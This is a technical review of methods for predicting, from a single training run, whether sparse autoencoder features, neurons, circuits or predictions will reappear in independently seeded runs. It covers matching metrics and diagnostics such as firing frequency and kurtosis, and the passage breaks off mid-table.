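# Predicting whether a learned structure will replicate from a single training run

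## What counts as replication, and how a prediction of it is scored

Training a neural network starts from random weights and usually shuffles the training examples. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so a second run with a different seed produces a different network even when the code and data stay the same. Only some of what the first network learned reappears in the second. A learned structure, which may be a neuron, a group of components or a prediction about one input, replicates when a matching structure appears in an independently seeded run. Retraining many times shows which structures replicate, but each run takes time and money, so researchers have looked for signs in a single run that a structure will replicate.

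Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much comes back for one widely used interpretability tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). When a language model reads text, each of its layers turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, the activations. People find these lists hard to interpret, because a single number in them often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites each list $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

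$$x \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, a_i$$

Each dictionary entry $a_i$ is a feature (sometimes called a "latent"). The number $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the feature fires, and it is zero for most features on any given token. Ideally, a feature stands for one thing a person can name, such as percent signs.

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. The runs used the same data and differed only in the seed for the SAE's initial weights. Only 30% of the features in one run had a counterpart in the other. The share was 42% for SAEs with 32,768 features trained on a smaller language model, Pythia 160M. The features without a counterpart, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, do not necessarily look like failures. One orphan in the Pythia SAE fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest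 available partner in the other run fired on short groups of characters inside longer words. The orphan's description scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automatic test of how well it fits, so a researcher who had trained only that SAE would have had no reason to doubt the feature.

A single-run diagnostic is a number computed from one trained artifact to predict whether a structure in it will replicate. A simple example is how often a feature fires. To judge a diagnostic, researchers must first decide what to rerun and what counts as the same structure.

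### Three kinds of rerun

Retraining the model itself is the rerun that takes the most compute. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found that 1–5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models that consistently fired on the same inputs. "A different seed" can cover several changes. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) separated these changes by comparing image classifiers that differed in their initial weights, the order of their training examples, or the examples themselves.

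SAE experiments keep the language model frozen and retrain only the SAE. Paulo and Belrose did this, as did Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), who trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 activations in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Each study trained its SAEs on the same data in the same order, so only the initial weights varied. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) used the same design in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, and they point out that a shared data order probably makes features easier to match. The published shares of matched features may therefore be somewhat too high.

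A shared seed can mislead more seriously than a shared data order. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Another group had used that collection to align features between adjacent layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the group's positive results probably depend on the shared seed.

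The rerun that takes the least compute involves no training and only repeats the analysis of a fixed model on different data. This is a common test for circuits. A circuit is a small subgraph of a model's components, such as attention heads and the connections between them, that researchers think produces a given behavior. To find one, they run the model on examples of the behavior, score each connection by its effect on the output, and keep the connections with the highest scores. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated this search on 100 bootstrap datasets, each drawn with replacement from the original one. The resulting circuits differed considerably because of the choice of examples, since the model stayed the same.

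Authors use "seed stability", or a similar phrase, for all of these. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) uses it for SAEs retrained on a frozen model. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), the section on circuit stability across seeds concerns one fixed model, Gemma-2-2B, and the seed determines the example prompts. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) compares circuits "across random seeds", which determine which examples the procedure deletes. The phrase is most misleading in *Geometric Stability* (2026), where a section called "Seed Stability of Vision Models" covers 170 vision models without retraining any of them. The seed only determines how a measuring procedure splits up each model's features, so the very small variation there (a median of 0.75%) is no evidence that retrained vision models agree.

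The distinction matters because results from one kind of rerun may not hold for another. A feature might appear in all 96 SAEs trained on one copy of GPT-2 but be absent from a GPT-2 trained from a new seed. Researchers might also find the same circuit every time they resample the prompts, even if it exists in only one model.

There is direct evidence that findings about predictions do not carry over. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained small classifiers on nine chemistry datasets, each time on a new bootstrap sample of the training data. Two classifiers trained this way differed in accuracy by only 1.3–4.2 percentage points on average, but they gave different labels to 8.0–21.8% of the test examples. Deep ensembles, which average several networks trained on the same sample from different initial weights, did not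 reliably reduce this disagreement rate. For these and two related methods that hold the data fixed, the effect ranged from a 22.3% cut to a 12.5% rise, depending on the dataset. Averaging networks trained on different samples cut the rate by 40–54% on every dataset.

In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, two image classifiers trained on the same data disagreed almost as often as two trained on separate data, and both rates were close to the classifiers' test error. Similar rates therefore don't show that the disagreement comes from the same source of randomness.

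### Measures of agreement

For SAE features the usual starting point is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Most of the SAE studies count two features as the same when the cosine between their decoder vectors (the $a_i$ above) is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. For example, the direction (1, 0) matches (0.8, 0.6), with a cosine of 0.8, but not (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6.

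An angle of 46 degrees is a strict cut-off in the hundreds or thousands of dimensions of a language model's activations, because two random directions there are almost always close to perpendicular. Lim and colleagues checked this by applying a random rotation to one of two dictionaries, which preserves its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no feature reached 0.7. The cut-off is still a convention, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising it shrinks the set of features that count as replicating, for every type of SAE they tried.

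A threshold leaves open whether two features may share a partner. Suppose one run learned $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$, and another learned $b_1 = (0.96, 0.28)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1)$. The cosines are:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| $a_2$ | 0.94 | 0.60 |

Many-to-one matching pairs each feature of the first run with its nearest neighbor in the second. Here that is $b_1$ for both $a_1$ and $a_2$, and both similarities pass 0.7, so 100% of the features replicate. One-to-one matching gives each feature a different partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. It pairs $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$, for a total of 1.56, compared with 0.94 for the opposite pairing. The similarity between $a_2$ and $b_2$ is below 0.7, so only 50% of the features replicate.

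Paulo and Belrose used a stricter version of the one-to-one rule. They matched the decoder vectors and the encoder vectors (which detect features in the activations) separately, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. The choice of rule matters less on real dictionaries than in the toy example. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same fraction of shared features when they let each feature take its nearest neighbor. Gerasimov and colleagues preferred many-to-one matching because it takes much less compute, and it matched nearly the same set of features as one-to-one matching (the intersection of the two sets was 97.8% of their union).

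Training and dictionary size seem to matter much more. Borobia and colleagues required two features to be each other's nearest neighbors, and at a cosine threshold of 0.7 only 1.1–3.9% of features passed. They trained their SAEs on activations from 1.5 million tokens, while Paulo and Belrose trained their Pythia SAEs on 8 billion. Since Paulo and Belrose found that overlap grows with training, the small dataset probably explains a good part of the gap. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3% of features matched one-to-one at the same threshold, but its SAEs had only 15 features each. The percentage of features that replicate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large the dictionaries were and how long they trained.

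All these figures compare two runs at a time. With more runs, each feature gets a score of its own. Gerasimov and colleagues pick one SAE as the anchor and estimate the reappearance probability of its feature $i$ as

$$\hat p_i = \frac{X_i}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of other SAEs and $X_i$ is the number of them that contain a match. They call a feature stable if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. With 20 other runs, a feature that reappears in 19 is stable, one that reappears in a single run is unstable, and one that reappears in 12 is neither.

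A label based on few runs is rough, so "stable" is a weaker label in a study with three seeds than in one with 96. In their main experiments, Lim and colleagues compared each anchor run with two others and called a feature stable if it matched in both. A feature with a true reappearance probability of 0.7 would be labeled stable 49% of the time and unstable 9% of the time.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, do without a threshold. Their pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) is the average absolute cosine over the best one-to-one matching $M$ of two dictionaries with $n$ features each:

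$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n} \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} |\cos(a_i, b_j)|$$

The PW-MCC for the toy dictionaries is (0.96 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.78, although only half of the features replicate at the 0.7 threshold. Song and colleagues report about 0.80 for TopK SAEs, a common type that keeps only the $k$ strongest features on each token. This average similarity is not directly comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 30%, which is the share of features above a cut-off. The two studies also used different language models, and Song and colleagues had selected the training settings that gave the highest PW-MCC.

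Circuits are sets of connections, or edges, so their comparison uses set overlap. The Jaccard index of two edge sets is

$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

If one circuit has edges 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the other has edges 3, 4 and 5, they share two edges out of five, and the index is 0.4. The index expected by chance depends on the size of the circuits. In a model with 10,000 edges, two random sets of 100 edges would share about one edge, for an index near 0.005, while two random sets of 5,000 would have an index of about 0.33. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) therefore reports the index as a multiple of its chance value. An index of 0.53 on a task about indirect objects was 205 times chance, while a higher index of 0.76 on a task called Docstring was 45 times chance.

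The index also falls when circuits differ in size, so a three-edge circuit inside a six-edge circuit scores only 0.5. *Circuit Condensation* therefore adds containment, the share of the smaller circuit that lies in the larger, which was 0.93 on the indirect-object task. Circuits with different edges can also have similar effects. In *CircuitSteer*, circuits from two draws of prompts had average edge overlaps of 0.58 and 0.77 on two tasks, but the steering vectors built from them (directions added to a model's activations to change its behavior) had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97.

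For predictions the standard measure is the disagreement rate, also called churn. It is the probability that two trained models $h$ and $h'$ give an input different labels:

$$\text{Dis}(h, h') = \Pr[h(X) \neq h'(X)]$$

Two classifiers can have the same accuracy and still label some images differently. If each labels nine out of ten images correctly, they disagree on two images when they fail on different ones, and on none when they make the same mistake on the same image.

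Some flips might be trivial, with one model giving a label a probability of 0.51 and the other 0.49. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) tests for this by comparing the predicted probabilities, and still finds significant differences between runs. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (Williams and Schuler, 2026) defines stability for models that predict a number. An algorithm is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-stable on fixed training data if, for every test input, two random seeds give predictions that differ by $\epsilon$ or more with probability at most $\delta$. If an algorithm for predicting medical risk is (0.1, 0.1)-stable, retraining with a new seed changes a patient's predicted risk by 0.1 or more at most one time in ten.

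### Scoring a diagnostic

Researchers can score a diagnostic by correlating it with replication. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. When researchers compute it on group averages, it can overstate how well the diagnostic predicts replication for individual features. Song and colleagues sorted matched features from Pythia-160M into five bins by how often they fire. The average cosine between partners rose with each bin, from 0.51 in the rarest to 0.96 in the most frequent, so a rank correlation across the five bins would be 1. But the features inside each bin vary widely. When Lim and colleagues used firing frequency to predict which individual features would replicate, on SAEs for a version of the same language model, it did only slightly better than guessing.

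They measured this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen structure that replicates gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one that does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Here are six made-up features:

| Feature | Replicates | Diagnostic | Share of tokens it fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 | 0.5% |
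| B | yes | 0.7 | 3.0% |
| C | no | 0.6 | 2.0% |
| D | yes | 0.4 | 1.0% |
| E | no | 0.3 | 0.4% |
| F | no | 0.2 | 0.8% |

Three features replicate and three do not, which makes nine pairs with one of each. The diagnostic ranks every pair correctly except D and C, so its AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Firing frequency ranks six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 6/9, or 0.67.

A diagnostic's score has to be compared with the score for firing frequency alone. Counting how often a feature fires takes almost no compute, and frequent features do tend to replicate more, so a complicated diagnostic that only tracks frequency is of no use. But a diagnostic can do better than frequency. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent features of one SAE reappeared in all eight others and that the rarest reappeared in none, but many orphans fired more often than features that all the SAEs shared. Lim and colleagues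 combined six statistics from a single run on Pythia-70M and reached an AUROC of 0.869, against 0.610 for frequency alone. They excluded features that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, because a diagnostic could otherwise score well just by identifying features that never fire.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a value of 0.869 does not mean that 87% of the predictions are right. It also does not give the probability that a particular feature will replicate, or a cut-off above which to trust one. In Lim and colleagues' data, about 76% of the labeled features were stable, so calling every feature stable would have been right about 76% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.5. The AUROC also depends on which features are tested. Lim and colleagues left out features that matched in only one of the two other runs. These are the hardest to classify, and an auditor with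 a single SAE cannot tell which ones to exclude.

Researchers have tried four families of diagnostic. The first uses the trained weights and activations directly. For example, Lim and colleagues measure how closely the other features in a dictionary crowd around a given one. The second measures flatness, which is how little the loss (the error that training minimizes) rises after a small change to the weights. In the third, resampling, researchers repeat an analysis on altered data and trust the results that persist. Anani and colleagues use this approach to guarantee that the certified parts of a circuit stay the same under a limited number of changes to the example set. The fourth replaces a set of retrained models with something that takes less compute, such as the confidence of a single model. Jiang and colleagues gave this approach some theoretical support by proving that if the combined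 predictions of many retrained models are well calibrated, so that labels with 80% of the votes are right 80% of the time, the expected disagreement between two of the models equals their expected test error.

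## Universal neurons in GPT-2: weight and activation statistics

In January 2024, Gurnee and colleagues made an early attempt to link replication to statistics that a researcher can read from a single model. They studied individual neurons. Each layer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, contains a few thousand of them. A neuron multiplies the layer's incoming activations $x$ by its input weights and adds a bias:

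$$z = w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b$$

The number $z$ is the neuron's pre-activation. A function $g$ maps strongly negative values to almost zero and leaves large positive values almost unchanged. The neuron adds $g(z)\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the activations that later layers take as input. The input weights and bias therefore determine which tokens the neuron fires on (those where $z$ is positive), and the output weights determine how its firing changes those activations.

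### Excess correlation

Gurnee and colleagues studied five GPT2-small models and five GPT2-medium models, which Stanford researchers had trained on the same text from different random seeds. They wanted the most favorable conditions for replication and assumed that changing the seed was the smallest possible change. They did not separate the effect of the initial weights from that of other random choices, such as the order of the training data.

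For each neuron in one copy, the researchers found the neuron in each of the other four copies whose activations had the highest Pearson correlation with its own over 100 million tokens. Storing the activations of two models would have taken 36 petabytes, so they computed the correlations from running totals.

A high correlation could still be misleading. Some of the activity in a layer is common to many neurons, so a search through tens of thousands of candidates might turn up a good match even if no particular neuron had come back. As a baseline, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of those neurons and repeated the search. A neuron that matches a mixture just as well as it matches a real neuron has no true counterpart. The excess correlation $\varrho$ of a neuron is the difference between the two searches, averaged over the four other models:

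$$\varrho = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{m=1}^{4} \left( r_m - \tilde{r}_m \right)$$

Here $r_m$ is the neuron's highest correlation with any real neuron in model $m$, and $\tilde{r}_m$ is its highest correlation with any random mixture from that model. If a neuron's highest correlations with real neurons in the other four models are 0.80, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.80, and its highest correlations with random mixtures average 0.20, its excess correlation is $0.80 - 0.20 = 0.60$.

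Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or 1.3%. The share was also 1.3% in Pythia-160M, but it was 4.2% in GPT2-small. Pythia-160M and GPT2-small have the same number of layers and neurons, so model size cannot explain the gap between them. They differ in training data and several training settings.

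Because the score is an average, a neuron could pass even if it were missing from one of the four models, but this seems to be rare. Among universal neurons in GPT2-medium, a neuron's best correlation was on average only 0.105 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar one. One extra training run would therefore have identified most of the same neurons as four.

The cut-off matters more, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on five GPT2-small models three quarters of the way through training, using 5 million tokens and scoring each pair of models separately. With a cut-off of 0.5, 5.7% of neurons were universal, close to the original figure. The share rose to 11.3% with a cut-off of 0.4 and fell to 2.4% with 0.6.

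### What universal neurons look like

Gurnee and colleagues then computed statistics for every neuron from its own model alone. They ranked each neuron against the others in its layer, since typical values vary a lot with depth. Universal neurons stood out on most of the statistics:

| Statistic | What it measures | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm, $\lVert w_{\text{in}}\rVert^2 + \lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert^2$ | Overall size of the neuron's weights | Large |
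| Input bias, $b$ | Pre-activation before any input arrives | Strongly negative |
| Firing rate | Share of tokens with a positive pre-activation | Low |
| Skew of $z$ | Lopsidedness of the pre-activations | Very high (about 0 for most others) |
| Kurtosis of $z$ | Weight of extreme values | Very high (about 3 for most others) |
| Vocabulary kurtosis | Whether the output weights favor or suppress a few particular tokens | High, especially in later layers |

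Several of these describe the same behavior. A negative bias keeps the neuron off unless the input pushes hard against it, so it fires rarely. Skew and kurtosis show whether it responds strongly when it does fire. For a pre-activation with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, they are

$$\text{skew} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3\right], \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right]$$

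A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. If a neuron's pre-activation is −1 on 99% of tokens and 5 on the remaining 1%, its skew is about 10 and its kurtosis about 98. One would expect this pattern from a neuron that detects one specific thing, and many universal neurons seem to work this way. For 18 of the 26 letters of the English alphabet, for example, GPT2-medium has a universal neuron that fires most strongly on that letter by itself and less strongly on tokens that begin with it.

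Vocabulary kurtosis requires no text. It is the kurtosis of the similarities between a neuron's output weights and the vector for each token in the model's vocabulary. A neuron that makes years more likely without affecting other tokens scores high. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) tracked this statistic during the training of OLMo-2 7B. The median started near zero (the score of a bell curve) and rose sharply early on, so the statistic reflects learning. The highest values were in the middle and final layers, which supports ranking neurons within a layer.

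Weight norm is informative because of weight decay, a standard training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it back up, which happens when a smaller weight would make the model's predictions worse. A large norm therefore suggests that the weights improve the model's predictions. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) provides some support for this in image classifiers. Removing the neurons in the top 10% by absolute weight cut the accuracy of two networks on CIFAR-10, a ten-category image dataset, to about 10%, which is chance. Twenty further rounds of training did not restore their accuracy, although the networks recovered from the removal of neurons in any other weight range.

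A neuron can be important to one model without reappearing in another, and a neuron with a large norm may not be interesting. Gurnee and colleagues found that most of the neurons with the largest norms in GPT2-medium fire on the marker that begins each text. They also found that many universal neurons have near-duplicates in the same model. One explanation they suggest is that weight decay favors spreading a computation over several neurons. If they are right, some universal neurons would have smaller norms than their importance implies.

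The low firing rate does not carry over to sparse autoencoders, where the features that fire often are the ones that tend to replicate.

Part of the link between kurtosis and universality may also come from how Gurnee and colleagues measured universality. Their baseline, a random mixture of thousands of neurons, can follow activity common to the whole layer but rarely reproduces one neuron's occasional spikes. Subtracting this baseline therefore probably favors neurons with high kurtosis. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because later work found a similar difference in kurtosis without subtracting a baseline.

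### Why a typical profile is not a predictor

Gurnee and colleagues started with neurons they knew to be universal and described their statistics. An auditor with only one model has to work in the other direction, using a neuron's statistics to infer whether it is universal. That inference depends heavily on how rare universal neurons are.

Weight norm alone has limited power to predict whether a neuron is universal. In GPT2-medium, the top tenth of each layer by norm adds up to about 9,830 neurons. Even if all 1,253 neurons that the paper counts as universal were in this group, they would make up only 13% of it.

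A test that combined several statistics might do better. As an illustration, imagine one that catches 90% of universal neurons and wrongly flags 5% of the others. These rates are invented, and they are generous. In a model with 100,000 neurons, of which 1.3% are universal, the results would be:

| | Universal | Not universal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,170 | 4,935 | 6,105 |
| Not flagged | 130 | 93,765 | 93,895 |
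| Total | 1,300 | 98,700 | 100,000 |

Only 1,170 of the 6,105 flagged neurons are universal, so about 19% of flags are correct, even though the test's AUROC would be a high 0.925. The same test's flags would be correct 44% of the time if 4.2% of neurons were universal, as in GPT2-small, instead of 1.3%. The test could wrongly flag at most about 1.2% of non-universal neurons for half its flags to be correct when 1.3% of neurons are universal.

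Such a test would still help in choosing which neurons to examine first, since a flagged neuron is about 15 times as likely to be universal as one picked at random. It would not justify claiming that a particular neuron will reappear after retraining.

### Larger models and attempts at prediction

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive follow-up. In it, two neurons in different models match if each is the other's nearest neighbor by Pearson correlation. There is no minimum correlation, so the rule is more lenient than a cut-off of 0.5. In two Pythia-160M models with different seeds, 3,156 of 36,864 neurons matched (8.6%). The same procedure found only 97 matches before training, so few of these matches are due to chance.

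The share of matching neurons falls as models grow. Among the Pythia models compared across seeds, it was 16.8% in the smallest, with 14 million parameters, and 5.3% in the largest, with 410 million. The comparisons for bigger models, up to about 30 billion parameters, were between model families, such as OPT from Meta and Qwen from Alibaba. Model families differ in much more than the seed, but the pattern was similar, with larger models having more matching neurons in total but a smaller share.

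Dravid and colleagues also offer a theory of why a neuron's own properties should predict whether it matches. They treat a neuron's activation as the sum of one main feature, which both models learn, and interference from other features, which each model mixes in its own way. The isolation score $s$ is the variance that the main feature contributes divided by the variance from everything else. If the interference in the two models is unrelated, the correlation between the two neurons is

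$$\text{Corr} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + 1/s)(1 + 1/s')}}$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the scores in the two models. If the main feature contributes four times as much variance as the rest in both models, the correlation is 0.8. If it contributes a quarter as much, the correlation is 0.2. A model has only so many neurons, so the theory predicts that it gives clean ones to the most important features and packs the others together.

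Simulated networks behaved as the theory predicts, but measuring $s$ directly in a real model requires knowing the main feature, so Dravid and colleagues used kurtosis as a stand-in. In Pythia, the average vocabulary kurtosis of matching neurons rose with model size, while that of the other neurons stayed near zero. Pre-activation kurtosis showed a similar gap. The neurons were matched between Pythia and OPT, so these results do not directly test retraining with a new seed.

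Matching neurons become rarer in larger models, which makes replication harder to predict because a larger share of the neurons a test flags will be false positives. But they also become easier to tell apart from the rest, which makes prediction easier. It is unclear which effect is larger, because Dravid and colleagues report averages for each group, which don't show how much the groups overlap.

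In one experiment, Dravid and colleagues compared two individual neurons from the same layer of Pythia-6.9B. A language model had labeled both as JavaScript neurons after reading the passages that activated them most, but only one had a match in OPT. They used each neuron to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection of code in six languages. The neuron with a match scored 0.98 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, while the other scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for choosing at random. This suggests that testing a neuron on labeled data may reveal more than a description based on its strongest examples, although a single pair of neurons is weak evidence.

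There is better evidence that replicating neurons matter to their model. When Dravid and colleagues silenced the 2,672 neurons in Pythia-160M that had matches in GPT-2, the model's predictions worsened much more than when they silenced the same number of other neurons from the same layers. Nandan and colleagues report a similar contrast in GPT2-small. They also found that more than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). An auditor with early checkpoints might therefore learn a good deal from reruns that stop early. But stopping very early would be risky, because in Dravid and colleagues' 410-million-parameter models, 9,770 neurons matched after 1,000 training steps and only 5,178 did at the end.

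None of these studies turned the profile into a classifier for individual neurons and measured its accuracy. Lim and colleagues came closest, in their work on SAE features. They tested counterparts of three statistics from Gurnee and colleagues' list: weight norm, input bias and firing rate. The norm of a feature's encoder weights, used alone, predicted replication with an AUROC of 0.614, about as well as firing rate, while the encoder bias reached only 0.545.

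## Sparse autoencoder features across 96 training runs

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) take little enough compute that researchers can retrain them many times and estimate how reliably each feature reappears. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, kept the 64 strongest on every token, and trained on a billion tokens. With one SAE as the anchor, each of its features could reappear in any of the other 95.

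The distribution of reappearance probabilities had two peaks. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The average was about 0.75, so a single extra run would contain a match for about three quarters of the anchor's features.

In this setup, the paper classes 45–52% of features as stable (found in at least 95% of the other runs) and 8–10% as unstable (found in at most 5%). The other 38–47% fall in between, and they must reappear roughly 60% of the time on average to bring the overall mean to 0.75. Most of the paper's comparisons are between stable and unstable features, so they describe those two groups better than the features in between.

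### How stable and unstable features differ

Stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Song and colleagues offer an explanation based on artificial data. They generated data from 800 known features in ten equal groups, some much more common than others, and trained SAEs with room for only 80 features. The number of SAE features that went to each group grew with the group's frequency to the power 1.4, so a group that appeared ten times as often got about 25 times as many features. The SAEs recovered the common groups well but had too few features to represent the rare ones, and what an SAE learns about a rare group is more likely to vary between runs.

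Frequency also predicts whether a feature reappears when the dictionary size changes. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs of nine sizes on text embeddings, which are vectors that summarize a whole passage. In SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 features, frequency predicted, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92, which features had a match in every larger SAE. Lim and colleagues got only 0.610 for replication across seeds, but they used different tasks and models and left out the rarest features, which are probably the easiest to classify.

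Stable features also contribute more to the SAE's reconstruction of GPT-2's activations. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of stable or unstable features, removing four unstable features for every stable one. Four average unstable features together fire about 0.72 times per hundred tokens, compared with 0.44 times for one stable feature. Even so, deleting the unstable features barely reduced the explained variance, which is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces, while deleting the stable features reduced it much more. The pattern was the same for GPT-2's next-token prediction error when the researchers replaced its activations with the SAE's reconstruction.

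Unstable features tended to respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Tro", while stable features more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or topics. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-32B, describe each feature from the passages that activated it. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively.

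These differences are large enough for a language model to tell the groups apart using only the descriptions. The researchers gave GPT-5 a set of 100 descriptions labeled 0 or 1, without explaining the labels, and asked it to label another 100, half from each group. It labeled 88 of them correctly.

An auditor would face a harder task, because a real dictionary has about five stable features for every unstable one. If GPT-5 made mistakes equally often on both, only about 58% of the features it labeled unstable would actually be unstable, even before counting features of intermediate stability. The wording of the descriptions also changes quickly away from the unstable extreme. Among features that reappeared in 5–10% of runs, "substring" had already fallen to 20.9% of descriptions and "phrase" had risen to 20.5%.

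An accurate description of a feature is weaker evidence that it will replicate. In the trained model, stable features were 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to have a description that scored perfectly on a test of predicting where the feature fires. But Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few features in these SAEs were stable, across a wide range of cosine thresholds, yet their descriptions could still score highly, so a researcher who looked only at the scores might not notice that anything was wrong.

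A feature's decoder vector also helps predict whether the feature is stable. Gerasimov and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in the decoder vector, to separate unstable features from all others. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of flagged features that are unstable with the share of unstable features that are flagged. F1 was about 0.73 when "unstable" meant that a feature reappeared in no other run, and 0.67 when it meant at most 10% of runs. Flagging every feature would score about 0.2. A classifier fitted on one SAE worked almost as well on another.

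Once fitted, the classifier is a single-run diagnostic because it needs only one SAE. But fitting it takes labels from many runs on the same layer, and anyone who has those runs can look for the feature in them directly. The more useful finding is that the same classifier works across seeds, which suggests that unstable features occupy a similar region of activation space in every run.

### The subspace returns but the directions do not

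Two SAEs can cover the same region with different features. Suppose one run learned three features that point along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learned these three:

$$b_1 = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}\right), \quad b_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right), \quad b_3 = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 0.67, so none match at the usual threshold of 0.7. Judging by the reappearance probability, nothing would seem to have replicated.

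Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in the GPT-2 SAEs. They first measured how many dimensions each group of features occupies, using the effective rank:

$$\text{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_k q_k \log q_k\right), \qquad q_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The singular values $\sigma_k$ measure how far a group of vectors extends along each of several perpendicular directions. A group that spreads evenly over 100 directions has an effective rank of 100. In samples of equal size, the effective rank was about 620 for stable features and 500 for unstable ones, out of a possible 768.

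They then tested whether the unstable features of different SAEs share a subspace. They found the few directions that best summarize one SAE's unstable features, and measured how much of another SAE's unstable features lies in the span of those directions. The amount was nearly as large as for the second SAE's own best directions, and this held as they increased the number of directions.

The evidence is less striking than the phrase "low-rank subspace" suggests, because a random vector in a 768-dimensional space would have about 65% of its squared length inside a 500-dimensional subspace. Agreement between SAEs is more informative when it involves only a few directions.

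Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic model to test whether sharing a subspace is enough to make features unstable. They created 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. They summed eight features to make each artificial activation, then used several seeds to train TopK SAEs on these activations.

The SAEs recovered the 80 unrelated features almost perfectly in every run. Features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, and they matched the true features poorly. But the planes themselves were much more similar across seeds than expected by chance. In a plane, any direction is a combination of two others, so many sets of features can reconstruct the data about equally well. The initial weights determine which set the SAE learns.

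The synthetic model shows that this mechanism can produce unstable features, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that some unstable features in real SAEs may arise in other ways.

### What the training settings predict

An auditor can predict part of the outcome without looking at any feature, because some settings produce more stable SAEs than others. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2:

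| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
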